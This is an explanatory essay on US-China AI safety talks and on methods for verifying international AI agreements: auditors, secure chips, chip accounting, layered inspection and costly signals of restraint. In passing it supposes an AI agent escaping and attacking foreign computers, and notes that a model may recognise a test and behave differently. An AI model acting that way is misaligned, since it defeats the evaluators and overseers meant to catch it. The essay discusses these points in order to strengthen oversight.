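Parallel safety works best against accidents that would hurt the country that caused them. It works less well when the harm would fall mainly abroad, or when a government thinks winning the race is worth a large risk. Sheehan acknowledges that it may not be enough.

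### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent mostly political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi both said humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country already had its own reasons for this policy, so neither was relying on the other to follow it.

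Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue after meeting in Beijing in May 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but kept chip exports out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The two sides held their first AI dialogue that month as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xinhua then reported that they had agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold another round of talks in November (*Urgent*, 2026).

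That announcement didn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Chinese negotiators apparently considered these points unresolved. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, lists questions for the next round. The two sides first need to agree on what counts as a serious risk or a loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government stays silent.

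These details matter because a government won't always want to use the channel. If an American AI agent escaped and began attacking Chinese computers, the United States would have a strong reason to warn China, which might otherwise mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. It would have less reason to report an embarrassing failure that China was unlikely to discover.

Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

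After the meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. Neither country could easily check such a promise, because an outsider can't see whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or just approved it.

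The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### A third party that sees more than it publishes

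If two laboratories trust the same auditor, neither has to show its evidence to the other. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm certain claims without publishing all the evidence behind them. METR did something similar when it assessed Anthropic using non-public evidence.

It is harder to find an auditor that both the United States and China would trust. Dong writes that Beijing sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that nobody outside China has checked. Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere design tests that third parties can repeat, without waiting for political trust.

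A secure computer could do part of the auditor's job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two governments could use a protected area of a chip that runs only code both have approved. One government supplies the model and the other the test. The chip releases the score without showing either side the other's secrets.

The tester also has to confirm that it was given the model the laboratory uses, because the laboratory could submit a well-behaved one and use another. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, would let the tester compare the two. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not be secure enough to keep out a government's hackers.

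Dong points out that one certificate isn't enough even then, since a model may recognize the test. Checks therefore have to continue after release.

Brundage suggests two ways to make audits less risky for the company or country that goes first. A law could require every company to share the same information, so that none of them loses by being more open than its competitors. Rivals could also take turns sharing a little at a time. Suppose each side would lose 20 units of value by revealing all its evidence. If A reveals everything at once and B reveals nothing, A loses 20. If they agree to alternate in ten equal steps and B doesn't reciprocate after A's first step, A can stop after losing 2.

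Brundage also proposes international rewards for whistleblowers. An employee might know that a laboratory had shown auditors the wrong model, something the auditors might never discover.

### Monitoring the chips

Developers need thousands of specialized chips to train a frontier model, and only a few companies can make them, so a rival has something physical to track. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

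In future, chips might be able to prove their location without a visit. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can't be more than about 500 kilometres away by cable. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If a cheater extracted that key, another computer could answer in the chip's place.

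Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors can try to account for all of the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose a banned training run needs 2 million chip-hours, and inspectors have confirmed how all but 300,000 were used. That data centre can't have done the banned run alone. But ten data centres with the same gap would have 3 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for a run spread across all ten. As developers get better at splitting training between sites, inspectors will have to watch smaller data centres too.

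Inspectors could check the records by rerunning a random sample of the declared work. If one job in 20 was falsely declared, rerunning 50 jobs would give a 92% chance of catching at least one. The inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A simpler method is to limit how much data can leave each group of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, because a 1,000-word answer is only about 6,000 bytes. But a developer training a trillion-parameter model across many groups might have to send about 2 trillion bytes in each update. Inspectors could enforce the limit without seeing any code, though developers may find ways to train with less communication.

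*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas with others into six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chips keep protected records of what they run | Some features are common, but not secure enough |
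| Taps on the network | A device compares data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs design and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | Total activity doesn't match the declared work | Needs design and testing |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the violation | Already in use, but hard for others to verify |

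The layers that depend on people are the most ready, but a determined government might defeat them by keeping a project small. If each person involved has a 2% chance of reporting a violation, a secret shared by 100 people has an 87% chance of coming out, compared with 18% for a secret shared by 10 carefully chosen people.

Because the layers work in different ways, a cheater would have to beat several at once. If six independent layers each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 95% chance. In practice the layers are not fully independent, since loyal staff would neither blow the whistle nor confess in an interview. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but expect cheaters to be able to evade the technical layers until engineers make much more progress.

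Cryptography could reduce how much these checks reveal. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row. Ten correct answers therefore convince him that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

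Dong says that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But a proof about one declared computation can't show that nobody ran another one elsewhere, so inspectors would still have to find all the chips. Even a perfectly monitored rule can be inadequate. Baker and colleagues point out that a model might still be dangerous even if a government confirmed that it had used less computing than the rule allowed.

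### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better monitoring tools can catch more cheating, but they can also extract more secrets from the same data. Daley argues that they could therefore leave two rivals with fewer agreements that both would accept, which adds a new difficulty to the transparency-security trade-off.

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. The agreement would reduce the risk of surprise without banning the runs. To check compliance, each country might collect records of how the other's chips were used. An AI system could combine those records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out how often a laboratory ran experiments, or how quickly the country could mobilize its chips in a crisis. The monitored country also has to worry about what future AI systems will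 find in stored data.

Suppose an agreement is worth 20 to the monitored country, and its rival insists on at least a 50% chance of catching a hidden run. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Data shared | Chance of catching a hidden run, old tools | Cost of secrets revealed, old tools | Chance of catching a hidden run, new tools | Cost of secrets revealed, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly records | 60% | 10 | 80% | 30 |
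| Weekly totals | 30% | 4 | 45% | 15 |

With the old tools, the two countries could agree to share hourly records. With the new ones, hourly records reveal too much and weekly totals catch too little. They might still agree on daily records, so better tools don't always prevent a deal. But the monitoring country can't just promise to use its old tools, because its rival couldn't check that promise.

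Daley expects this problem to reinforce itself. A country that fears spying shares less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else the data might reveal. The monitored country should also be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. In the example, a sealed device might analyse the hourly records and report only violations. If the device kept the 80% chance of detection but reduced the harm from lost secrets to 8, the two countries could agree again.

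States have done something similar with aircraft. The Open Skies Treaty allows countries to fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. The observed country can inspect a plane to make sure it carries only the agreed sensors, and can also insist on supplying the plane itself. AI records may be harder to filter. Even a monthly report that a laboratory has stayed below the limit reveals something about its schedule, and Daley says nobody yet knows whether filtering would work against a determined government.

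Daley also wants experts whom both sides trust to try to defeat the monitoring. They would publish how well it worked but keep the methods of evasion secret, so that opponents couldn't exploit the remaining doubt as easily as they could in the test-ban debate. The monitoring would also have to be fast, because a warning would come too late if inspectors discovered a hidden training run only after the laboratory had copied the model.

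These methods would help only if both countries wanted an agreement. A country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival early warning, however well the monitoring protects its secrets.

### Why intentions need costly signals

Tests can show how a model behaves, and inspectors can count chips, but neither can show what a government will do with powerful AI. A peaceful government and an aggressive one might own the same models and get the same test results. To tell them apart, a rival has to look for actions that an aggressive government would lose too much by taking.

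In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Adversaries who feared this enough might attack before the United States could build such AI.

The United States could make a public promise, knowing that breaking it would damage its reputation. But the prospect of that damage may not always be enough to deter a government. Suppose a government would lose 50 by breaking its promise and gain 30 by threatening a rival. Even an aggressive government would keep its word. If powerful AI raised the gain to 500, the promise would no longer restrain it. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise now, behave well for years, and break it once it had the advantage.

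OpenAI's charter has a similar weakness. As Felstead notes, the company promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI loses little by making this promise now, but it would gain the most from breaking it just when the rival was about to win.

Governments also change, so even if the current one is sincere, its successor may not be. If each new government has an 80% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that three in a row will keep it is only 51%.

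Patell and Guest consider making aggression very difficult or impossible, which they call a "foreclosure guarantee". A government might, for example, build its AI systems so that they couldn't carry out certain attacks. Its rival could then check the systems instead of guessing at the government's intentions, although it would face the usual difficulties of checking a secret military system. Brundage points out that a government may refuse to limit itself this way because it wants to keep its options open or deter an attack by looking threatening.

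A rival may not need complete reassurance. Suppose it would attack only if it saw more than a 10% chance that the United States would use AI to threaten its survival. If it were certain that the United States would gain the power to do so, it would hold back only if it put the chance of the United States using that power at 10% or less. But if it saw only a 25% chance of the United States gaining that power, it could put the chance of its use as high as 40% and still hold back.
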